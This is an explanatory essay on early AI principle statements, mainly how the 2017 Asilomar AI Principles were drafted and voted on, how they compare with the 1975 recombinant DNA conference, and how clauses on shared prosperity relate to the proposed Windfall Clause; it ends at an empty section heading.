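# Early statements of principle for advanced AI, from the Asilomar Principles onward

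## What these statements are and how they differ

Since 2016, researchers, companies, universities and campaign groups have published lists of commitments and norms for artificial intelligence, referred to here as principle sets. The best-known early set is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short clauses from a conference held in California in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the conference. OpenAI's Charter, the Montreal Declaration and the tenets of the Partnership on AI date from the same few years. In 2025, two campaigns called for outright prohibitions.

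These statements all address which commitments people should settle on before AI becomes powerful enough to reshape society. Such commitments are easier to make early, because people agree more readily to share benefits that nobody has yet, and a company that has not built a dangerous system gives up little by promising not to build one. But early drafters also know the least about the technology. If they write a commitment precisely enough to be binding, it may turn out to cover the wrong kind of system, and if they make it vague enough to remain applicable as the technology changes, it may never forbid anything.

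### Outcomes, procedures and thresholds

A substantive principle concerns the outcomes AI must serve or avoid. Under Clause 15 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), for example, the prosperity that AI creates should be shared broadly, to benefit all humanity. A procedural principle concerns how people must make decisions about AI, for instance by consulting the public or letting outsiders audit a system. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) contains one, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is procedural because it requires the public's agreement without specifying what the public should want.

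Some clauses are hard to classify. Under clause 16 of the Asilomar Principles, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. This clause looks procedural, but it doesn't specify which humans should choose or by what method.

Two terms for future systems recur throughout the literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary by document. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Asilomar Principles use "superintelligence" without defining it and elsewhere refer to "advanced AI" and "highly autonomous AI systems", so two people could sign the same clause with quite different systems in mind. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the closest to building such systems.

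A trigger is the stated condition under which a commitment requires action. In clause 22 of the Asilomar Principles, the trigger is a system designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity. Such a system must be subject to strict safety and control measures, but the clause gives no figure for how rapid the growth must be. FLI's open letter of March 2023 had a somewhat firmer trigger: the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.

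A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that a rule forbids regardless of its benefits. The Statement on Superintelligence is a borderline case under this strict definition, because its signatories set conditions for lifting the prohibition they called for.

### Who issues a statement and what a signature binds

The Future of Life Institute drafted the Asilomar Principles with the attendees of a conference it convened. It kept the principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), and then invited anyone to sign them online. They now have 5,720 signatures. An earlier tally on the same site counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among 3,542 signers, so about two in three came from outside the field.

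A person's signature does not bind their employer. When the California legislature endorsed the Principles in August 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) described them as having the endorsement of "AI research leaders at Google DeepMind, GoogleBrain, Facebook, Apple, and OpenAI". The signers were individuals, not companies. (California's own measure was a concurrent resolution, which records the legislature's opinion and puts no duty on developers.) Individuals also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), including Yann LeCun, listed as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, listed as chief executive of Nvidia. A chief executive can direct the company he works for, but his signature does not commit his successor.

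A charter is a company's own statement of the purposes and limits meant to guide it. It applies to the organisation, nobody outside signs it, and the company can rewrite it. The Partnership on AI, an association that large technology companies founded in 2016, has eight tenets that also apply to organisations. Members accept the tenets by joining, but no single member controls the text.

Public declarations are a more loosely defined group. The Université de Montréal issued the Montreal Declaration after consulting citizens, and both individuals and organisations may sign it. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the Asilomar approach, classes the Montreal Declaration as a stakeholder initiative. It places the declaration alongside Amnesty International's Toronto Declaration, which came from civil society, and the ethics guidelines of a European expert group, which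 came from the state side.

People who sign an open letter are usually asking someone else to act. The 31,810 people who signed FLI's March 2023 letter called on AI labs to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. Most of them had no lab, so they could not keep or break the commitment themselves. Their signatures are evidence of their opinions, and sometimes of considerable courage towards an employer.

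| Date | Document | Issuer | Who puts a name to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Tenets of the Partnership on AI | Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft | Member organisations |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | FLI | Individuals (5,720) |
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | The company alone |
| May 2018 | Toronto Declaration | Amnesty International and Access Now | Civil-society organisations |
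| June 2018 | Google's AI principles | Google | The company alone |
| August 2018 | Resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles | California legislature | Legislators, by vote |
| December 2018 | Montreal Declaration | Université de Montréal | Individuals and organisations |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | The expert group |
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | FLI | Individuals (31,810) |
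| May 2023 | Statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Center for AI Safety | Individuals, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | A coalition of non-profits | Individuals and organisations |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | FLI | Individuals (134,015) |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | A coalition, through FLI | Count not public |

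The dates on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website need some care. The website dates an open letter to 28 October 2015, though other organisations were reporting it that January, and dates a set of principles to August 2017, though people were already signing them that January. It dates the Statement on Superintelligence to 22 September 2025, so the table gives only a season for that statement. In the most recent appeal in this line, FLI reported, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York in late September 2026 called on states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons that November.

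### The Puerto Rico meeting of 2015

The organisers of the 2017 conference could draw on two earlier meetings, the more recent of which was their own. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers from universities and industry to San Juan, together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided the money and organisational support. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no press and did not share anyone's remarks without permission. The programme covered topics from job losses and carmakers' liability to whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in machine ability, was science or fiction.

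The Puerto Rico meeting produced a set of research priorities, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the open letter was released with them. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, dated 11 January 2015, reports more than 70 signatories among AI scientists and safety researchers; the total has since passed 11,000. The letter was easy to sign, since signers agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", but laboratories did not have to stop doing anything. CSER (2017) called the Asilomar conference a sequel to Puerto Rico, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke at both. In 2017 participants tried for the first time to agree on norms of conduct as well as topics for study.

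### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

The other precedent was an earlier conference at the same venue, on the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium of the human gut. The next step was to put the product into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after a colleague raised the danger. Within a year new methods had made such recombinant DNA far easier to produce, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until a conference could assess the hazards. Grace (2015) found that they universally did so, in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

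About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) began from the principles that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk. It derived four levels of containment from these principles. At the lowest level, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they entered through air locks, worked under negative air pressure and showered on the way out. Riskier work also required biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier molecules too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. The statement asked scientists to postpone a short list of experiments, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than 10 litres of any culture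 whose product might be harmful. The organisers described the scheme as provisional and expected to revise it.

Binding force came later, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research. According to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by Talbot, an official, an NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted draft guidelines that December. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, then took them to a public meeting and issued them in the summer of 1976. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that they were at first binding only on research with NIH support. Other federal agencies then adopted them for the work they funded. Scientists complied out of professional obligation and for fear of losing NIH money, according to the National Library of Medicine's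 *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH (2002) reminded institutions that even a privately funded project had to comply if the host institution received any NIH support for recombinant DNA research.

Accounts differ on whether private companies complied voluntarily. Talbot says they did, under a registration scheme that NIH added in 1980. The National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply. Both agree that Congress passed no statute. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, and none reached the floor of either house.

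### Why the comparison is disputed

FLI chose the site deliberately, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, and some writers find the parallel with the 1975 meeting encouraging. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the lesson from it that oversight and innovation can coexist. Luis Campos, a historian of science, was more guarded, telling Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways.

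Grace compared the two cases point by point and found that in both, the risks were new, hard to evaluate, and too serious to learn about by trial and error. The cases differ most in timing. The biologists worried about experiments already planned, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled little discussion of dangers five or more years off. The organisers had also kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the programme. The 2017 principles extend to autonomous weapons, the distribution of wealth and superintelligence, so FLI sought agreement on the kind of question the biologists had set aside.

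It is also unclear what the 1975 rules achieved. Laboratories widely followed them, but the feared hazards turned out to be almost nonexistent, so compliance doesn't prove that the rules prevented harm. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but declines to say how much.

Blue and Hogan object to the model itself because, in their view, it lets the people who develop a technology define the problem and leaves the public to react. Events after 1975 weaken this objection a little. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a community worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board let the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few restrictions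 of its own. So laypeople could get a real say, but it came from a city council, and only after the scientists had written the rules under discussion.

Their point about money is harder to answer. The scientists who led the 1975 meeting worked largely on public funds, while many of those behind the 2017 principles had a financial stake in AI. Berg, whom Blue and Hogan quote, warned in 2008 that the approach depends on scientists from publicly funded institutions acting early, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". RAND argues more cautiously that whether any older model fits AI depends on how the technology develops, including what it costs to build and whether it needs physical assets that someone can monitor. But the biologists in 1975 had a funder willing to make their recommendations a condition of its grants. The companies building advanced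 AI in 2017 raised their own money, so no grant-maker could cut off their funding for ignoring a principle.

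## How the Asilomar Principles were drafted and approved

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisers of the 2017 conference wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision for the technology. The guests met at Asilomar for five days in early January. Researchers with FLI grants presented their work at a two-day workshop, and the guests debated the principles and voted on them during the two-and-a-half-day conference that followed.

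### The guests

Blue and Hogan put the attendance at "over 1000", while IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director was there, put it at 150, which is about right. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017), an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), printed a group photograph with a caption that accounts for 147 people, including six who arrived too late to be in it. FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) has at least eight more names, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, which brings the total to roughly 155. Blue and Hogan may have confused guests with signatories, since more than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles online within months.

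At least eight of the guests worked for DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. At least five worked for OpenAI or were about to join it, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Yann LeCun of Facebook, Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page also attended. Guests from outside the AI industry included Stephen Goose, director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch; Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief; the psychologist Daniel Kahneman; and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

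Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the guests were mostly American and European. He reported that some had good connections in their own governments, but realised they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

### From published reports to a final survey

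The organisers started from other people's documents, including the Partnership on AI's tenets and long reports from Stanford University, the White House and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, all published in the months before the conference. Lucas Perry of FLI read everything the team had found and extracted the opinions. The team then grouped similar opinions and cut the bureaucratic language. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and another of FLI's founders, started this work, and it was finished over a series of long conference calls. Tegmark writes that the team also added unpublished opinions that influential people had voiced in talks and elsewhere. This gave the organisers considerable discretion, because they had to judge whose unpublished opinions were influential.

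The list still contained ambiguities and contradictions. In December 2016 FLI sent it to the participants, asked them to suggest improvements and missing principles, and revised it heavily in response. All this happened quickly. The IEEE's report, one of those Tegmark cites, is dated 13 December, about three weeks before the guests arrived.

At Asilomar the guests split into small groups to discuss the principles that interested them most. The groups wrote detailed comments, several new principles and sometimes competing versions of the same principle. Alexander, who took part over lunch, found it hilarious. He called most of the drafts "generic platitudes", such as the idea that the benefits of AI should go to everybody, and compared the debaters to people hallucinating in a sensory deprivation tank.

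Yet people argued hard over these platitudes. At Alexander's own table, a Harvard professor explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Friends at other tables told Alexander that some people rolled their eyes and others became very emotionally invested, and his girlfriend heard that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". His account of the other tables is second-hand, but Tegmark also recalls thorny and sometimes contentious discussions.

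Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo soon afterwards that the guests had been setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". He also said they had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with that question. But he thought it had to come first, because an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible weapon.

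FLI then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle. Some principles won over 97% support, and the organisers kept only those with at least 90%. Tegmark writes that the consensus "allowed us to set a high bar", which suggests that they chose the figure after seeing the results and so could have chosen which principles survived. There is no sign that they used this to their advantage, and the cut-off excluded some of Tegmark's favourite principles. They then passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium, and Tegmark says most participants felt comfortable endorsing the whole list.

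Outsiders can check little of this. The guests had an informal understanding about confidentiality, called a "FrieNDA", and FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. Conference policy also discouraged reporting who had said what. Neither FLI's account nor Tegmark's gives the number of voters or the result for each clause. Gizmodo pointed out that the list had no provision for updates, whereas the biologists of 1975 had called their scheme provisional.

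### What the 90% rule does

The number of voters is unknown. With 120 voters, for example, a clause would have needed 108 votes, so 13 opponents could have blocked it. With 150, it would have needed 135 votes, and 16 opponents could have blocked it. If the organisers counted support as a share of everyone surveyed, a guest with no opinion had the same effect as an opponent.

The easiest way to get past such a small group is to use wording that its members can interpret in their own way. In a hypothetical vote, 120 people consider two clauses about wealth. One would have AI companies pay a fixed share of their profits into a public fund, and 20 people object. The other would have prosperity "shared broadly", which some voters take to mean higher taxes and others take to mean cheaper goods, and five object. The vague clause passes with 96% support, while the specific one fails with 83%.

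Something similar seems to have happened with clause 19, on "capability caution". It states that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus about them. The computer scientist Dan Weld, who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that as a scientist he of course agreed, but that the clause bothered him because to him it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about job losses and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a computer security laboratory and also signed, commented on the clause that "we should assume that AI will become maximally capable" and prepare accordingly, which is itself a strong assumption about upper limits, though a cautious one.

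At least some of this openness was deliberate. The first clause makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of research, and Aguirre said of it to Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He mainly wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as make them faster and stronger.

Noncommittal wording didn't guarantee approval, though, apparently because the subject itself could be too contentious. Tegmark names one principle that failed, "consciousness caution", which said that people should avoid strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings. It has almost the same form as the clause on capability and requires just as little of anyone. It went through many versions, the last of which replaced the controversial word "consciousness" with "subjective experience". That version got 88% of the vote, which would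 be about two votes short of approval with 120 voters and three votes short with 150.

The 90% threshold was sensible for FLI's stated purpose of finding out what the field agreed on. If the list had passed by only a bare majority, almost half the attendees could have disowned it. The threshold is much less suited to choosing policy, because it removes the questions that divide people, which are the ones they most need decided.

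Tegmark concedes that some clauses sound about as controversial as "Peace, love and motherhood are valuable", but he argues that many have "real teeth", as negating them shows. For instance, claiming that superintelligence is impossible contradicts clause 19, and calling research on existential risk a total waste contradicts clause 21. By contrast, he recalls, the most alarming word in FLI's 2015 open letter was "pitfalls". This is a fair answer to the charge that the clauses are empty, but his two examples only require signatories to give up an opinion, not companies to stop doing anything.

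Every clause could also have had strong support even if few guests backed the whole list. If each of the 23 clauses had exactly 90% support, and each guest's votes were independent of one another, about 9% of guests (0.9 to the power 23) would have backed all 23. With 120 voters, that is about 11 people.

Real votes are rarely independent. If the same 10% of the room opposed every clause, the other 90% would back the entire list, but if each clause had different opponents, nobody might back all of it. The table gives these limits for several levels of support. Its figures are illustrative, not survey results.

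| Support for each clause | Share backing all 23 if votes are independent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 31% | 0% | 95% |
| 97% | 50% | 31% | 97% |
| 99% | 79% | 77% | 99% |

Tegmark's remark that most participants were comfortable endorsing the whole list therefore needs some explanation. Average support may have been nearer 97% than 90%, or the dissenters may have been mostly the same people each time. Some guests may also have signed a list that included a clause they disliked, as Weld nearly did. Signing a sheet passed round an auditorium is more public than answering a survey, and few people will refuse to sign in front of their colleagues over one clause in 23.

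Alexander thought the whole conference worked in much this way. He wrote that it made everyone aware that everyone agreed on the value of research into aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He meant this partly as praise. One of the best-received talks was about breaking the taboo on AI safety, and the speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who had studied the subject in secret from his professor and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. A vote with a high threshold can help people in that position by showing them that others share their concern, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept the same rule.

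### The objection to an invitation-only meeting

Blue and Hogan object that the people developing AI got to define the public's problem. FLI published the principles and many of the talks, but the public had no chance to shape the agenda or the discussion. Blue and Hogan think this matters all the more because existing AI systems disproportionately harm people already disadvantaged by race, gender or poverty, and neither the conference nor the principles took account of those people's perspectives. They find it especially troubling that a mostly white and economically privileged group claimed to speak about benefits for all humanity.

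They also cite a meeting held in 2000. The lawyer and medical ethicist Alexander Capron brought many of the organisers of the 1975 meeting back together, along with philosophers, historians and government officials, to ask whether its method still suited new technologies. The participants agreed that it didn't, because opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests in genetics had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. In 2017 FLI used a similar method for AI, a field with at least as much money in it as genetics had in 2000.

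Blue and Hogan get some of the supporting detail wrong. They list Meredith Whittaker among the industry critics who were conspicuously absent, but she is in Tegmark's photograph. So is Kate Crawford, who had co-chaired a White House symposium on the social and economic effects of AI the summer before. Blue and Hogan also say that human-rights organisations were missing, although Goose came from Human Rights Watch. They say much of the programme was about ways to circumvent regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to make legal systems and treaties fairer and better able to keep pace with AI. Alexander thought the discussions of arms races pointed to a need for regulation.

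None of this answers their main point. The other five critics they name (Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble) don't appear in the photograph's caption. FLI also chose the guests, compiled the first list, revised it and set the threshold for approval.

Aguirre had given the organisers' justification in 2017, seven years before Blue and Hogan wrote. He told Gizmodo that they hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" and also to ground the process in the expertise of developers, who understand what systems are coming and what they can do. This is a good reason to rely on developers for the clauses on self-improving systems and on verifying that AI is safe, where an uninformed public might ask for something impossible. It is a poor one for the clauses on liberty or shared prosperity, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify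 anyone to say how wealth should be distributed. The economists, lawyers and philosophers at the conference supplied some of the missing expertise, but they too came by invitation. The Montreal Declaration's drafters later took a different approach and consulted citizens.

### Who signed

Anyone could sign the list once it was online, but the text was final. CSER, whose director had attended the conference, soon reported more than 1,500 signatures. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), a later resolution on the principles, puts the number of signatories at 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others.

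Those two figures add up to 5,720, which is still the total on FLI's website, so either signing stopped by 2023 or FLI stopped updating the count. The researchers' share fell from about 38% in Gizmodo's count to 31%. Even if every guest at the conference signed, about 97% of the signatories had no vote on the wording.

Official descriptions of the signatories are rather generous. The resolution calls the 3,923 others leaders in government, industry and academia, and an analysis for the California Assembly calls the researchers "the world's leading AI researchers". FLI took signatures through an open web page. Tegmark says that volunteers checked the names on its 2015 letter and later ones to remove prank signatures such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet". Such checks can confirm that signatories are real people, but not that they are leaders in their fields.

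The best-known signatories played varying parts in the drafting. Gizmodo singled out Stephen Hawking, Musk, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Jaan Tallinn. Kurzweil is on the official list of participants, and Musk and Tallinn are in Tegmark's caption. Hawking is in neither, so he seems to have endorsed a text that others had debated. Several of the researchers whom FLI quotes as signatories took part in person, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Guru Banavar, then chief science officer for cognitive computing at IBM.

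However, Altman's place on the participant list doesn't establish how he voted or whether he signed. Blue and Hogan report that Whittaker was absent from both the conference and the list of signatures. She did attend, so if they are right about the signatures, she chose not to sign.

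## What the Asilomar clauses require and what they leave undecided

An outsider checking whether a promise has been kept needs to know who made it, who can hold them to it, what would break it and who settles disputes. The Asilomar clauses rarely include all of this. Many have "AI systems" or "AI technologies" as their subject, so they don't name a person or company responsible for meeting them. The table gives the most natural reading of nine clauses in the Future of Life Institute's text.

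| Clause | Who owes the duty | To whom | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, race avoidance | Teams developing AI | Other teams and the public, by implication | Refusing to cooperate on safety standards |
| 10, value alignment | Designers of highly autonomous systems | Everyone, by implication | Building a system whose alignment nobody can assure |
| 11, human values | Designers and operators of any AI system | The people it affects | A system at odds with dignity, rights, freedoms or cultural diversity |
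| 14, shared benefit | Unstated | As many people as possible | Unclear |
| 15, shared prosperity | Unstated; perhaps companies and governments | All humanity | Keeping the gains among a few |
| 17, non-subversion | Whoever controls highly advanced AI | Society | Using that control to subvert civic processes |
| 18, arms race | Unstated; in practice, states | Unstated | A race between at least two states |
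| 22, self-improvement | Developers of such systems, by implication | Unstated | Running one without strict safety and control measures |
| 23, common good | Developers of superintelligence | All humanity | Developing it for one state or organisation |

None of the nine clauses provides a judge, so the table has no column for one. In the whole list, only clause 8, on AI in the courts, gives anyone a checking role. It requires that "a competent human authority" be able to audit the system's explanation of a decision.

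### Shared benefit and shared prosperity

Under clause 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Taken literally, this counts how many people benefit and ignores how much. A translation app that saves a billion people a minute a week would rank above a medical system that cures 10,000 people of a fatal disease. The clause also leaves "possible" undefined. A company that charges $20 a month could nearly always reach more people by charging $10, which would put nearly every company in breach unless "possible" means "commercially possible", a reading that would excuse almost all of them.

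Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) reviewed the principles for the Federation of German Scientists in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. They took "empower" to mean strengthening people's capacity to act, and worried that readers would treat the common good as the sum of everyone's maximised self-interest. They wanted a plain requirement that AI serve the common good. Blue and Hogan add that the clause does not indicate how people would obtain these benefits in an unequal world.

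Clause 15, on shared prosperity, is easier to test because income can be measured. Suppose AI raises the world's income from 100 to 200, and the income of the poorer half of the population rises from 10 to 12. That half is better off, but its share of world income has fallen from 10% to 6%, and the richer half has received 98 of the 100 units of new income. Whether this prosperity has been "shared broadly" depends on whether the clause is read as being about absolute gains or about shares of income.

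| Reading of "shared broadly" | Income the poorer half would need | Met at 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves are richer than before | More than 10 | Yes |
| Nobody falls below a set minimum | Depends on the minimum | Perhaps |
| The poorer half keeps its share of world income | 20 | No |
| The two halves split the new income equally | 60 | No |
| The two halves end up with equal incomes | 100 | No |

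The clause's closing words, "to benefit all of humanity", fit the weakest reading, since both halves did benefit, but few people would call a split of 98 to 2 broad sharing. Even the weakest reading is hard to apply, because the clause covers only prosperity "created by AI". If the poorer half would have reached 13 without AI, then AI made it poorer by 1, even though its income rose. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so a company accused of breaching the clause could always dispute the comparison.

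Bill Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, saw this problem within weeks of the conference. He wrote that a society could satisfy clauses 14 and 15 by paying displaced workers just enough to live on, while the owners of the large AI systems became enormously rich. He feared the gap would then become biological, because the rich could buy enhancements to their brains. Bartosch and colleagues thought broad sharing would require a different economic system, which the drafters had not called for and so probably did not intend.

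That also depends on the reading. To keep the poorer half's share at 10%, the richer half would have to give up 8 of the 98 units it gained, or about 8%, which is less than ordinary taxes take. An equal split of the new income would require 48 units, nearly half the gain, and at that level Bartosch and colleagues have a point. In either case the money would have to cross borders, and no tax authority collects from rich countries on behalf of the world's poor.

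### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) tried to turn this general aim into a contract. An AI company would promise now to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous by historical standards. They cited clause 15 as a sign that leading researchers already accepted the goal. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and their funders included FLI and OpenAI.

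The contract specifies what clause 15 leaves out. The signatory company owes the money to a "distributor", a body that would spend it for the common good. A court decides whether the company has breached the contract by failing to pay the sum due. What the company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of all the world's economies. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

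O'Keefe and colleagues work through an example in which a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
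| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so Apple would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one existing firm, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, in the second band or above.

The payment, about 0.18% of world output, is vast but small next to what most readings of clause 15 would require. In the example above, where world income reaches 200, it would be less than 0.4 units. If all of it went to the poorer half, that half's income would rise from 12 to about 12.4, but it would need 20 to keep its share. One company's payment could make up the whole difference only if its profits reached about 14% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine any company passing 10%.

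The schedule also collects more if a single company earns the profits. A company with profits of 5% of world output would pay about 0.8% of world output. Five rivals with 1% each would earn the same total but pay less than 0.05% between them, because each company's profits would reach only the top of the second band. The poor would be no better off with five rivals, unless competition had lowered prices.

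#### Why a company might sign early

The proposal relies on commitments being cheap while nobody knows who will have to honour them. In a shorter version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) supposed that a company had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. A flat 10% over 41 years gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which doesn't change the argument much. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million.

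This also matters legally, because American company directors must act in the company's interest, and courts judge such decisions by what the directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a small start-up, but the options were a reasonable award when Facebook granted them.

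By the same reasoning, the offer is attractive only for a limited time. As a company's chance of a windfall rises, the expected cost of signing rises too, and the companies whose signatures matter most become the least willing to sign. OpenAI had by then capped its first investors' returns, a related measure that O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent.

#### Profit shifting and enforcement

A signatory could try to avoid its windfall obligation by moving profits to a subsidiary or sister company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count profits across the whole group, wherever it earned them. A signatory could also pay the money out as dividends before the windfall debt came due. But the law allows dividends only out of a company's surplus after liabilities, and a binding windfall debt would be a liability.

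A company that had signed a windfall clause could also try to avoid paying by selling its AI to a company that had not. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose money if the company sold the assets for less than they were worth to it. But if the same people owned both companies, they would lose nothing by agreeing on a low price, and the distributor would have to prove in court what a unique AI system was worth.

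The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that the clause could be drafted tightly enough to prevent escape. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a signatory with annual profits of $11 trillion and reckoned that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. That figure would be right for a contract that took nearly all the profit. Under the schedule above, the company earning $5 trillion would save at most $488 billion a year by escaping, which could still fund a very large legal effort.

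Winning in court might not be enough either. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post from a project on the proposal's viability in common-law countries, points to a lack of satisfactory remedies if a developer breaks its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company in this position would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation, but a company willing to threaten judges could presumably withhold the AI too.

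Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could pay in shares and sell new investors a class of stock with a prior claim on the profits. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, an online reply, rejects this because a prior claim helps investors when a company goes bankrupt, and a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the clause anyway. The clause reduces investors' returns when the company does very well. This objection seems right for an ordinary prior claim. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the project may not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives prove unavoidable.

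Some critics would rather governments taxed the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes often have more democratic legitimacy, and they don't want the contract to get in the way of a tax. Their main argument for a contract is that it can send money abroad, whereas taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the contract as a middle way and adds that profits should also be shared because generative AI draws its value from centuries of human work in the training data. On that view, the money is partly compensation, and the people whose work trained the systems have the strongest claim to it.

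The Windfall Trust, a later proposal for a body to hold the money, is based on the minimum-income reading in the earlier table. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust's assets would belong to all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest first, creating an income floor that rises over time. The proposal places no limit on how rich everyone else becomes.

### Non-subversion in three cases

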